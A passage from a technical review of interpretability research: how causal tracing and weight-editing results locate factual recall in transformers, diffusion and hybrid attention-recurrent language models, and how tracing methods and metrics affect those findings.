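Park and Jo tested edits at the first and last subject tokens, the token after the subject and the first answer position. Edits worked best at the last subject token and still worked well at the first, but their success dropped sharply after the subject. Edits worked across a broad range of layers, but best in the early to middle ones. This range overlapped with the tracing site but did not match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers for each model by testing edits directly.

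In diffusion models, edits with longer answers often failed:

| Tokens in the answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | – | 100% | 97% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

The main cause was that the researchers had optimised the new value for a fully masked answer, but diffusion models fill in some tokens before others. In LLaDA, they took edits after which the model initially predicted every token correctly, then revealed one correct token. In 33 to 53% of cases, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong.

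The correction includes partly filled answers when optimising the value, but leaves the edited layers and the weight-update rule unchanged. A failed edit is therefore poor evidence that the researcher chose the wrong location.

Guo and colleagues also edited early MLPs in LLaDA and Dream and left attention unchanged. In their tracing experiments, attention in the first layer had mixed the wording of the relation into the subject's vector. They reasoned that the key must therefore vary with a question's wording, so an edit based on one sentence might not work for another.

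The Multi-View Edit method creates several versions of the same statement by masking different words and adding context. It averages the keys from these versions and finds one value that works for all of them. The method raised success on CounterFact paraphrases from 54% to 68% in LLaDA and from 72% to 99% in Dream, compared with an edit that did not mask the relation words.

They also tested reverse questions, which give the new object and ask for the subject:

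| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, one version of the statement | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, many versions | 63.2% | 83.6% |

A forward edit did not help with reverse questions, even though both models can use words on either side of a gap. Trigger strength explains this well. Across 1,000 edits in LLaDA, reverse questions activated only 8% of a forward update, compared with 56% after the researchers added a reverse key and 61% with many versions.

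The same explanation works less well for paraphrases, which activated 61 to 62% of the update under all three methods, even though the effect on the answer more than doubled with many versions. Most of that gain must come from a better value rather than a better match between keys.

### Does tracing predict the best layer to edit?

Hase and colleagues tested whether a layer with a strong trace for a fact is also a good layer to edit that fact. Suppose restoring the MLPs around layer 6 recovers 80% of the lost probability for one fact and 5% for another. If tracing is a good guide to editing, an edit at layer 6 should work better for the first fact.

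They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, restoring five MLP layers together, and edited each fact at nine different layers. The rewrite score measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

In GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but edits within that range still worked.

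Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added almost nothing.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for the trace to explain. Most of the 94.7% may reflect the failure of edits in the last layer.

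This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found much the same when they measured paraphrases and specificity, and when they used GPT-2 XL and other editing methods. They also tested other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model had already learned. Across these tasks and methods, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the trace added at most 3.2 percentage points.

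The clearest positive relationship came from a task called Fact Forcing, which trains the model to give the correct answer when the subject is noisy. The task closely resembles causal tracing, but even there the trace added only about 3 points.

The finding seems to contradict the layer and token sweep by Meng and colleagues, who found that the best layers for editing matched the early site, but they compared averages over many facts. Two facts could have their strongest traces at layers 3 and 18 and both be easiest to edit at layer 6. The average trace might still peak near layer 6 even if individual traces don't help predict the best layer to edit.

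Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing helped to identify the last subject token as a good place to edit. Later researchers have mostly adapted to the objection instead of disputing it. Sen Sharma and colleagues cite it as a reason to test all three Mamba matrices, and Park and Jo cite it as a reason to measure editing success at each layer.

### What a successful edit can show about storage

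A successful edit shows that later parts of the model can use what the changed weights write at that token. If the edit also generalises and stays specific, the keys there must be similar across wordings and different enough between subjects. These findings about how a model represents a subject help to explain why edits fail at tokens after the subject or in late layers.

Editing experiments do not show that the edited weights held the original fact. In the second step of ROME, the researcher searches for any value that makes the whole model answer "Paris". The search can find a value that outweighs "Seattle" even if the old answer comes from other layers or from attention. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some do. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If that is right, successfully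 editing one of these layers cannot show which one the model used before the edit.

The successful MLP edits in Qwen2.5 therefore do not show whether its early attention stores facts. A gain from editing attention as well would not show this either, because an edit can add information that the attention weights did not previously hold. In Mamba-2.8b, successful edits to W_o make it the most practical matrix to edit, but the evidence that it stored the original facts is no stronger than the evidence for W_a or W_g.

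## Exchange experiments on models that combine attention and recurrence

Hybrid language models combine attention with recurrent layers, so they keep two separate memories of a prompt. Researchers can delete one memory, or replace it with the corresponding memory from another prompt, and see how the answer changes. In Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, exact retrieval from the prompt depends on attention, while the recurrent memory has more influence on the language of the answer. In four other hybrids, recurrent layers can also retrieve a fact from their own memory, but the effect is usually too weak to change the answer.

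All of these experiments use facts given in the prompt, such as an entry in a short dictionary. They do not test where a hybrid stores facts it learned in training.

### Three hybrid designs

Qwen3.5 has one attention layer after every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design. The 4B and 9B models have 32 layers each, 24 with Gated DeltaNet and 8 with attention. Falcon-H1 runs attention and a Mamba-type recurrence in parallel in every layer. Nemotron-H-8B puts recurrence, attention and MLPs in separate layers. Of its 52 layers, 24 are recurrent (Mamba-2), 4 are attention and 24 are MLPs.

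Qwen3.5 also has a separate MLP in each layer, as does Granite-4.0-H, an IBM hybrid that uses attention in 4 of its 40 layers and Mamba-2 in the others. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes a newer hybrid with an MLP after each recurrent or attention part. In these models, researchers could restore MLP outputs separately from the outputs of the mixing layers, which is impossible in Mamba-2.8b.

A Gated DeltaNet layer stores values under keys in a matrix *M*. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) gives the update as

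$$M_t = \alpha_t M_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = M_t q_t$$

Here *k* is the current token's key, *v* is its value and *q* is the query that reads the memory. The number α controls how much of the old memory remains, and β controls how far the layer moves the stored value towards the new one. Suppose the memory returns 4 for a key of length 1, and the new value for that key is 10. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the memory returns 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 after the update. Mamba only fades old content and adds new content, whereas Gated DeltaNet can also correct what it stored under a particular key.

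After reading the memory, the layer normalises the result and multiplies it by an output gate, as *DeltaTrace* (2026) also describes. Restoring the memory's output without the gate could therefore give a misleadingly low effect, for the same reason as restoring *s* without *g* in Mamba. Restoring the complete output of the layer's mixing part avoids this problem.

### The attention cache and the recurrent state

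The attention cache, or KV cache, contains the keys and values that attention layers store for earlier tokens. The recurrent state contains the recurrent layers' memory and the last few inputs to their short convolutions, if they have any.

Later tokens can use earlier text only through these two memories. A researcher can therefore split a prompt into a context and a question, run the model on the context, change one of the memories, and then run the model on the question as usual. This separates what the two kinds of memory contribute, but it does not locate a fact in a particular layer, because the change affects many layers at once.

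### Keeping only one memory

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, gave hybrid models a context and then kept the attention cache, the recurrent state or both. Two tasks required exact retrieval, either of the value for a key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries or of the item at a given position in a list. In the other two, the context told the model to answer in a certain language or described a persona, such as a pirate.

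| Model and task | Both memories | Attention cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B: dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B: list | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B: language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-4B: persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Falcon-H1-3B: dictionary | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Falcon-H1-3B: list | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Falcon-H1-3B: language | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
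| Falcon-H1-3B: persona | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The models kept 64 to 98% of their full accuracy on exact retrieval with only the attention cache, but failed all 600 test runs on each of the two tasks with only the recurrent state. Shorter dictionaries and lists did not help, so a lack of space in the recurrent state alone does not explain the failure.

The attention cache contains the language instruction. When Qwen3.5-9B had only this cache and was asked to name the requested language, it gave the English name 90% of the time but hardly ever gave the name in the requested language, so it could report the instruction without following it. Falcon-H1-3B did not show this contrast clearly on the same question.

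The recurrent state also holds some information about which words were in the context, but not enough for exact retrieval. Afendulev and colleagues gave the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether "sleep" was among the words. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes for 87% of related words, but for only 10% of unrelated ones. With only the attention cache, it made no such errors.

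Other hybrids depend on attention for retrieval too. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) removed attention from two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6, and retrieval fell to 0%. When 15% of the attention heads were kept, retrieval remained nearly perfect. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) converted a transformer with about 1 billion parameters into a hybrid and kept only ten of its attention heads, 2% of the total. The hybrid recovered over 95% of the original model's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks.

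These results show what the attention and recurrent layers each do in trained hybrids, not what recurrent layers are capable of. Models with only recurrent layers can do some retrieval of this kind. A hybrid may never learn to retrieve through its recurrent state because its attention layers already retrieve the information. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) makes the similar point that removing a component after training is not equivalent to training a model without it.

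Emptying a memory also puts the model in a state it would not normally reach, so some of the failures could come from the disruption itself. A software problem can cause the same failures. In many public implementations, if the model receives the question as one block of several tokens, it ignores a restored recurrent state and behaves as if that state were empty, without reporting an error. Afendulev and colleagues found this in one model, where the restored state had no effect on the logits until they fed in the question one token at a time.

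### Exchanging the memories of two prompts

Afendulev and colleagues combined memories from two contexts to avoid leaving either memory empty. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. For example, context A might contain the value "red" and an instruction to answer in French, while context B contains "blue" and an instruction to answer in German. If attention supplies the value and recurrence determines the language, a model given A's attention cache and B's recurrent state should answer "red" in German.

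Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B did this in every test, and Falcon-H1-3B did it in 99% of tests. Both memories came from ordinary prompts, so these results are better evidence for the division than those from the experiments with an empty memory.

The division is less clear in larger Falcon-H1 models. The value still followed the attention cache in every test, but the persona followed the recurrent state in only 87 to 89% of tests with the 7B model and 71 to 72% with the 34B model. In both models, the attention cache alone preserved the persona slightly better than the recurrent state alone. Attention's role in exact retrieval is therefore more consistent across these models than recurrence's role in style.

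### Retrieval after the last attention layer

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found that some recurrent layers can still retrieve a fact. They used two-step questions. For example, the model is given 17 facts, including that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and is then asked where the ball is. It must first work out "Alice" and then use that name to find "garden".

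Kale and colleagues first copied the final token's running vector from one prompt into another, one layer at a time. In Nemotron-H, recurrent layers helped carry the name forward, and attention was mainly responsible for turning it into a place. Attention accounted for 95% of that step on one version of the task, although only 4 of the model's 28 mixing layers use attention.

They then tested the five recurrent layers after Nemotron-H's last attention layer by replacing their memories at the final token with memories from another prompt. In one run, the replacement memories had Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and in the other, the locations were swapped. Everything else came from the original prompt, including the vector entering these layers and the recent inputs to their short convolutions.

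If the recurrent layers look up Alice in their own memory, "kitchen" should gain on "garden" in the second run. Kale and colleagues measured this as

$$\sigma = \Delta\ell(\text{kitchen}) - \Delta\ell(\text{garden})$$

where Δℓ is the change in a word's logit between the two runs. They also required "kitchen" to gain on the correct answer to the replacement prompt's own question, to rule out the possibility that the memory had merely carried that answer across.

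| Model | σ (logits) | Change in the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 0.98 | × 2.7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 0.51 | × 1.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.41 | × 1.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.27 | × 1.3 |

The layers appear to find the place using the name, not just the fact's position in the prompt. When Kale and colleagues rearranged the facts to separate the effects of name and position in Nemotron-H and Granite-4.0-H-Small, the answer moved towards the place stored with the name. Swapping the locations of two people the question was not about had almost no effect in Nemotron-H.

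Three other hybrids showed no such retrieval. RecurrentGemma-9B has a different kind of recurrent memory, which a query cannot search by key. Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 have Mamba-2 layers like those of the four successful models, so the architecture alone does not explain the difference. Even Nemotron-H-8B hardly showed the effect when the answers were room numbers instead of places.

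### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The measurements are compatible because Afendulev and colleagues counted exact answers, whereas Kale and colleagues measured changes in logits. Suppose "garden" starts 4 logits ahead of "kitchen", which makes it about 55 times as likely. A shift of 0.98 logits toward "kitchen" reduces this to about 20 times. The recurrent memory has had a clear effect, but the model still answers "garden", so a test that counts exact answers would not detect it.

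Kale and colleagues found the same in their own models, where the exchange changed the odds in ordinary runs but not the top answer. When they also left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of tests in which the memory's answer replaced the original one rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H and by between 1 and 11 points in the other three models.

The studies also tested different models. Kale and colleagues did not exchange memories in Qwen3.5 or Falcon-H1, because their test needs a purely recurrent layer after the model's last use of attention. Neither model has one, since Qwen3.5 ends with an attention layer and Falcon-H1 has attention in every layer. The studies' results overlap on RecurrentGemma-9B and agree there. Michalak and Abreu found no retrieval without attention, and Kale and colleagues found none after the last attention layer.

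Recurrent layers in four models can search their memory by key, so Afendulev and colleagues' conclusion that the recurrent state does not work as a searchable memory for specific items is too strong for hybrids in general. But both studies support the narrower conclusion that hybrids depend mainly on attention to produce an exact answer from the prompt. A direct comparison would apply Afendulev and colleagues' method to Nemotron-H-8B and measure logits as well as exact answers.

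### Recurrent layers tell attention what to look for

Recurrent layers also help with retrieval before the lookup. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied this in Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H. They call all such recurrent layers "linear attention". Each prompt contained eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one of them.

To find where retrieval happens in Qwen3.5-9B, they removed all layers above a certain point and read the answer from what remained. Accuracy stayed at chance level until they kept layer 19, an attention layer. They then tested the three recurrent layers just before it, layers 16 to 18, in two ways:

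- **Removal.** They set the recurrent outputs of these layers to zero and left the MLPs in place. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but the share of layer 19's attention that went to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06.
- **Transplant.** They took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the recurrent outputs at the final token from one to the other. The model then answered the copied question in 99% of cases.

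The model still answered correctly without these layers because later attention layers compensated, so removal alone would have understated their importance. Smaller models were less able to compensate. Removing the corresponding layers reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite-4.0-1B.

Zeng and colleagues then checked which part of layer 19 depends on the recurrent layers. When they calculated its query without layers 16 to 18, layer 19 gave the correct entry the most attention in only about half of the prompts. When they instead calculated its keys without those layers, it still did so in every prompt. The recurrent layers therefore mainly determine the query, rather than how the keys represent the dictionary entries.

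The recurrent state itself carries this information. Copying the states of layers 16 to 18 just before the final token also redirected 99% of answers. Zeng and colleagues copied these states after the model had read the question, when they could already contain the key to look up. Afendulev and colleagues took the state from the context alone, before the question, which may explain why copying it failed in their dictionary task.

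The timing also helps explain why the attention cache alone was enough for retrieval. With an empty recurrent state, the recurrent layers can still process the question and build a query from it. This link between the two studies is an inference, but it fits both sets of results.

Recurrent layers in different hybrids can do the same job. Zeng and colleagues replaced the relevant recurrent layers in Granite-4.0-1B with those from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they removed the layers without replacing them. When they set the recurrent outputs of the inserted layers to zero but kept the MLPs, accuracy was 28%, so the MLPs cannot replace the recurrence in this task.

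### An in-context fact in Qwen3.5-2B

A small experiment in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) comes closest to ordinary causal tracing in a hybrid model. The prompt was "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", followed by the start of the answer, "Your dog's name is". A second version replaced Pepper with Rocky. Jumle copied the running vector at one position from the Pepper run into the Rocky run and measured how much of the difference between the two answers this recovered.

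Across seven facts, copying the vector at the name recovered the whole difference up to block 19 of 24, where the effect dropped sharply. Copying the vector at "dog" in the question recovered none of it in any layer. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which uses only attention, gave the same overall result. The models therefore read the answer from where the prompt stated it, not from the subject in the question.

Part of this result follows from the setup. The two prompts differ only in the name, so replacing its vector in the first layers amounts to changing the word. It is more informative that the effect lasts so long, since this means later layers still read the name from its original position. Block 19 is also one of the attention layers that Zeng and colleagues found to retrieve answers in Qwen3.5-2B, so the drop fits their account.

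The subject is the same in both prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether the model needs to recognise it. The zero at "dog" shows only that the vector there does not contain a usable copy of the name. Jumle could not check this by cutting connections in Qwen3.5-2B, because Gated DeltaNet combines all earlier tokens in one state.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

In the Pepper example, the model has to find an answer that is already in the prompt, whereas completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" requires it to recall "Seattle" from its weights. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL found a strong effect at the last subject token for facts recalled from weights. The absence of an effect at "dog" is consistent with that finding, and hybrids may still have an early site.

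*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) studied transformers whose prompts gave one answer while their training suggested another, and found that larger models tended to prefer the memorised answer. Because a model can have both answers available, an experiment on stored facts in hybrid models would need to keep the answer out of the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that hybrids handle the two kinds of fact differently. When Zeng and colleagues kept only the first 24 layers of Qwen3.5-9B, it retained 94% of its retrieval performance but only 47% of its performance on six knowledge-related tests. Performance on the knowledge tests improved gradually as they kept more layers, with no sudden jump at any one attention layer. Michalak and Abreu found that hybrids with 15% of their attention heads kept 84% of their performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.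 But these tests also require reasoning and choosing between given answers, so they provide only weak evidence about stored facts.

*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* assumes that the MLPs and embeddings hold most of the original model's knowledge, so it uses a lower learning rate for them when converting transformers into hybrids. It does not test this assumption.

The exchange experiments cannot test it either. Afendulev and colleagues changed only the two memories, and Zeng and colleagues deliberately left the MLPs in place when they removed recurrent outputs. The method Kale and colleagues used to find where a name becomes an answer always gives an MLP a score of zero, because copying the final token's vector just before or just after an MLP has the same result.

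A limited search of preprints found no experiment that traces stored facts in a hybrid model or in RWKV. Nemotron-H and Qwen3.5 would be good candidates for the original experiment, because researchers could restore attention, recurrent and MLP outputs separately at the last subject token.

Exchanging memories between prompts could help show whether a model's answer depends mainly on its attention cache or its recurrent state. A researcher could run the model on "The Space Needle" and "The Colosseum", combine the attention cache from one with the recurrent state from the other, and continue from the combined memory with "is in the city of". If the answer matched the landmark whose attention cache was used, attention would be the main route for information about the subject to reach the end of the prompt. This would not show which layers supplied the fact, since both memories can contain the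 results of earlier MLPs.

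## Comparisons that test why model families differ

No published experiment has isolated why early attention has a strong effect at the last subject token in Qwen2.5 but not in most GPT and LLaMA models. Choe and colleagues ruled out multi-token subjects as the only cause and concluded that no single design feature they compared explains the pattern. Models made by further training Qwen mostly keep the effect, so it probably arises before that training and could come from either Qwen's architecture or its original training.

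The size of an effect also depends on how researchers corrupt the subject. In GPT-2 XL, switching from a subject swap to noise can make the MLP peak two to five times as high. It is therefore unsafe to compare effect sizes in Qwen2.5, traced with noise, with those in Mamba-2.8b, traced with subject swaps.

### Subjects with a single token

If early attention in Qwen mattered only because it joins the tokens of a name, the effect should disappear when the name is a single token. Choe and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts that had single-token subjects, adapted from CounterFact and reworded so that all the models gave the same answers. They repeated the restoration experiment on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation of Qwen.

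The families still differed. The effects in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B remained concentrated in the early MLPs, while Qwen and its distillation had stronger early attention effects than the GPT models. The Qwen result compares attention across families, so it does not show whether attention or MLPs have the larger effect within Qwen.

The result limits what early attention can be doing, because when the subject is a single token, the tokens before it are identical in the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring the clean attention output at the subject can therefore only bring back information about that one token, either from its own value vector or from how strongly it attends to the earlier tokens. If the prompt begins with the subject, the token can attend only to itself, and the attention output is a fixed linear function of its normalised vector. The test cannot show whether early attention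 in Qwen converts the word into a form that later MLPs can use or supplies some facts itself.

In all four models, the token right after the subject had a larger effect when the subject was a single token than when it was longer. Choe and colleagues suggest that a model can build up knowledge across the tokens of a long name, but has to continue at the next word after a short one. This is speculative, because the two sets of prompts also differ in their facts and wording, and single-token names are likely to be common ones. A better comparison would use a short and a long name for the same thing, such as "Microsoft" and "Microsoft Corporation". The shift occurred in every model, so it cannot explain why Qwen differs. However, tracing only the last subject token may miss part of the recall for short names.

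### Width, heads, attention type and vocabulary

Choe and colleagues also compared the designs of seven models. The last column shows which module they attribute the early effect to, although elsewhere they say the Qwen models use both modules.

| Model | MLP width | Heads per layer × layers | Attention | Vocabulary | Early effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 25 × 48 = 1,200 | Multi-head | 50,257 | MLP |
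| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 32 × 16 = 512 | Grouped-query | 128,256 | MLP |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | Grouped-query | 128,256 | MLP |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and its distillation | 8,960 | 12 × 28 = 336 | Grouped-query | 151,936 | Attention |
| Qwen2.5-14B and its distillation | 13,824 | 40 × 48 = 1,920 | Grouped-query | 152,064 | Attention |

**MLP width.** The Qwen models have wider MLPs than GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but LLaMA-3.1-8B has the widest of all and still shows the MLP pattern. The ratio of MLP width to residual stream width does not separate the families either. According to the models' published configurations, it is about 5.8 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.7 in Qwen2.5-14B, with the other three models in between.

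**Number of heads.** One Qwen design has the fewest heads in the table and the other has the most, whether counted per layer or in total, so neither a small nor a large number of heads can explain the attention effect.

**Attention type.** LLaMA and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, so this feature is not enough to produce the effect. It does not seem necessary either, because GPT-2 Large has ordinary multi-head attention and still showed an early attention effect.

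**Tokenizer and vocabulary.** All the models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging frequent sequences of characters. Choe and colleagues argue that vocabulary size cannot explain the pattern because LLaMA-3.2-1B has a vocabulary about as large as Qwen's but behaves like GPT-2 XL. This counterexample is weaker than the others, because all the models in the table with vocabularies of more than 150,000 tokens show the attention pattern and the rest show the MLP pattern. GPT-2 Large is again a better counterexample, because it has the same vocabulary as GPT-2 XL.

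However, GPT-2 Large is only one model, and Meng and colleagues did not single it out when they traced it. The seven models also cover only five designs from three families, because each distilled model has the same design as its base model. Such a comparison can rule out the claim that a particular feature explains the difference by itself, but it cannot rule out combinations of features. Choe and colleagues conclude that several design choices probably interact with one another and with training.

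### Biases in Qwen's attention

The table leaves out a difference between Qwen2.5 and LLaMA. Qwen2.5 adds a bias, a vector that is the same for every token, when it calculates queries, keys and values, and LLaMA does not. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026), a study of how to compress a model's stored keys and values, reports that the bias accounts for most of the length of Qwen2.5's key vectors.

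GPT-2 has biases too, so their presence alone does not distinguish it from Qwen. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that GPT-2's query biases align with the key at the first position of a prompt, which helps explain why the model attends so strongly to that position.

But Qwen combines biases with rotary position embeddings, and this changes what a key bias does. The following argument comes from the attention equations, not from a published test. Without rotation, the score that token *i* gives to token *j* is

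$$q_i^{\top}(k_j + b) = q_i^{\top}k_j + q_i^{\top}b$$

where *b* is the key bias. The last term is the same for every token *j*, so it disappears when the model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With rotary embeddings, a rotation *R* that depends on the distance between the tokens comes between the query and the key:

$$q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}(k_j + b) = q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}k_j + q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}b$$

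Now the last term changes with distance but not with the content of token *j*. It can make a head prefer, for example, the current or previous token, whatever the words are. Early heads with such a preference could process names in a regular way.

Among GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen2.5, only Qwen2.5 has both features. GPT-J is evidence against both being necessary, because Meng and colleagues saw a noticeable early attention effect in it even though its attention projections have no biases.

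The value bias is easier to assess. *BEFT* (2025), a study of fine-tuning only the biases of a model, shows that it adds the same constant to a head's output wherever the head attends:

$$A(V + b_v) = AV + b_v$$

*A* contains the attention weights and *V* the values. Each token's weights add up to 1, so the bias comes out unchanged and is the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring an attention output therefore recovers no information through the bias.

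Knockouts differ because setting an attention output to zero also removes the constant that later layers have always received. Part of the damage from knocking out early attention in Qwen could come from losing this constant and be unrelated to facts. LLaMA has no such constant. A researcher could check this by replacing the output with its average over many prompts instead of zero, which would keep the constant.

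No published study seems to have tested whether these biases affect factual recall. The closest is *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), which examined the extremely large values in a few entries of a model's internal vectors. Adding a "key-value bias" reduced these values in GPT-2 but not in a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters. This bias works like an extra token that other tokens can attend to, so it differs from the biases in Qwen2.5. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a feature has the same effect in every architecture.

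### Inherited weights

Models that start from another model's weights mostly keep its pattern of effects. The DeepSeek distillations resemble the Qwen or LLaMA models they came from. Park and Jo found Qwen's secondary attention effect in Dream, which started from Qwen2.5.

These comparisons are informative because distillation and diffusion training differ so much. But further training can also change a pattern, as it did when GPT-2 Medium became the diffusion model DiffuGPT-m.

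However, a model that inherits Qwen's weights also inherits its biases, its number of heads and its vocabulary. The resemblance would look the same whether the architecture or Qwen's original training caused the attention effect. Dream's later training also used only about 3% as many tokens as Qwen2.5's original training, so it is not surprising that much of the original mechanism survived.

The resemblance is also less consistent in the knockout experiments by Choe and colleagues, where the three distillations of Qwen gave three different results.

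Separating the effects of architecture from those of training requires a model that has the same type of layers as another but did not inherit its weights. LLaDA comes close, since it has LLaMA-style layers and its developers trained it from scratch. Park and Jo found that its early site depends mainly on MLPs, as in LLaMA, which would fit an architectural cause. But Guo and colleagues found an attention effect in LLaDA's first layer, and LLaDA's training objective also differs from LLaMA's. A cleaner experiment would be to train two small models on the same text, one with attention biases and one without, and repeat this from several random initializations to check whether any difference could be due to chance.

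### Noise, subject swaps and the choice of metric

Zhang and Nanda measured how much tracing results depend on the procedure. They built 145 pairs of factual recall prompts, where the two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. In GPT-2 XL, they corrupted the subject with noise or by replacing it with the subject of the paired prompt, then restored MLP outputs at the last subject token.

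With a window of five layers, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly appeared with a swap. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the swap peak. This held for both probabilities and logit differences. GPT-2 Large also showed sharper peaks under noise.

No fixed factor converts one method's results into the other's. When Zhang and Nanda traced GPT-J on arithmetic, the swap gave a peak up to four times sharper for addition and subtraction, but the two methods gave nearly the same result for multiplication.

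Their evidence that noise disrupts mechanisms as well as hiding the subject comes from testing GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The attention heads that copy the answer normally gave 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". With noise added to the second "John", they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John", so they no longer clearly selected either name. Restoring the heads that guide them recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise.

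In this task, a head in the first layer normally helps GPT-2 Small by detecting that "John" occurs twice. With noise, restoring this head appeared to *harm* the prediction. Zhang and Nanda explain that noise may disturb early layers most because they receive the noisy embeddings most directly. Qwen differs from LLaMA in the early attention layers, and the four studies that compared attention with MLPs in Qwen2.5 all used noise. Zhang and Nanda did not restore attention in their factual experiments, so their results do not show whether the effect in Qwen would grow or shrink with a swap instead of noise.

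The choice of metric changes which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Damage to the prompt | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A value above 1 means the last token had the larger total effect. With noise and logit differences, the middle tokens had the larger total effect.

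Part of the reason may be that a small increase in an unlikely answer's logit barely changes its probability. If an answer has a probability of 1%, raising its logit by 1 adds about 1.7 percentage points, while raising it by 4 adds about 35, roughly twenty times as much. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues, who included logit differences in their measurements, reported attention effects in Qwen2.5 at the middle subject tokens as well as the last.

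Measuring effects by probability can also miss modules that make the right answer less likely. If the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of only 3%, restoring such a module can lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer logit differences.

Subject swaps avoid unfamiliar embeddings, but they do not guarantee a natural internal state. Grant, Han and colleagues found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025) that three common types of intervention often produced vectors unlike those in ordinary runs. In their example, all the original vectors lie within a circle of radius *r*. Combining the first coordinate of one vector with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the circle, at a distance of √2 × *r* from the centre. Restoring one module's output after a subject swap may also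 produce an unnatural vector, because it adds a clean attention or MLP output to a vector that represents a different subject.

An unnatural vector can be harmless if its unusual part does not affect the layers under study. But it may also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, and the intervention can then appear to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary recall. Grant and colleagues constructed artificial examples of this second case but did not test whether it happens in traces of factual recall. They also stress that an unnatural vector does not by itself invalidate a result.

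### How much of a network a window covers

Zhang and Nanda also tested whether restoring several layers together exaggerates the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL. They compared the joint effect of restoring a window of layers with the sum of those layers' individual effects. When they corrupted prompts with noise and measured the effect in probability, the joint effect's peak was 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum's for windows of three, five and ten layers. The peak for single layers was weak. They advise researchers to try single layers first and use windows only if the individual effects are too small.

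A window of ten layers also covers a different share of each network:

| Model | Layers | Share covered by ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | 64 | 16% |
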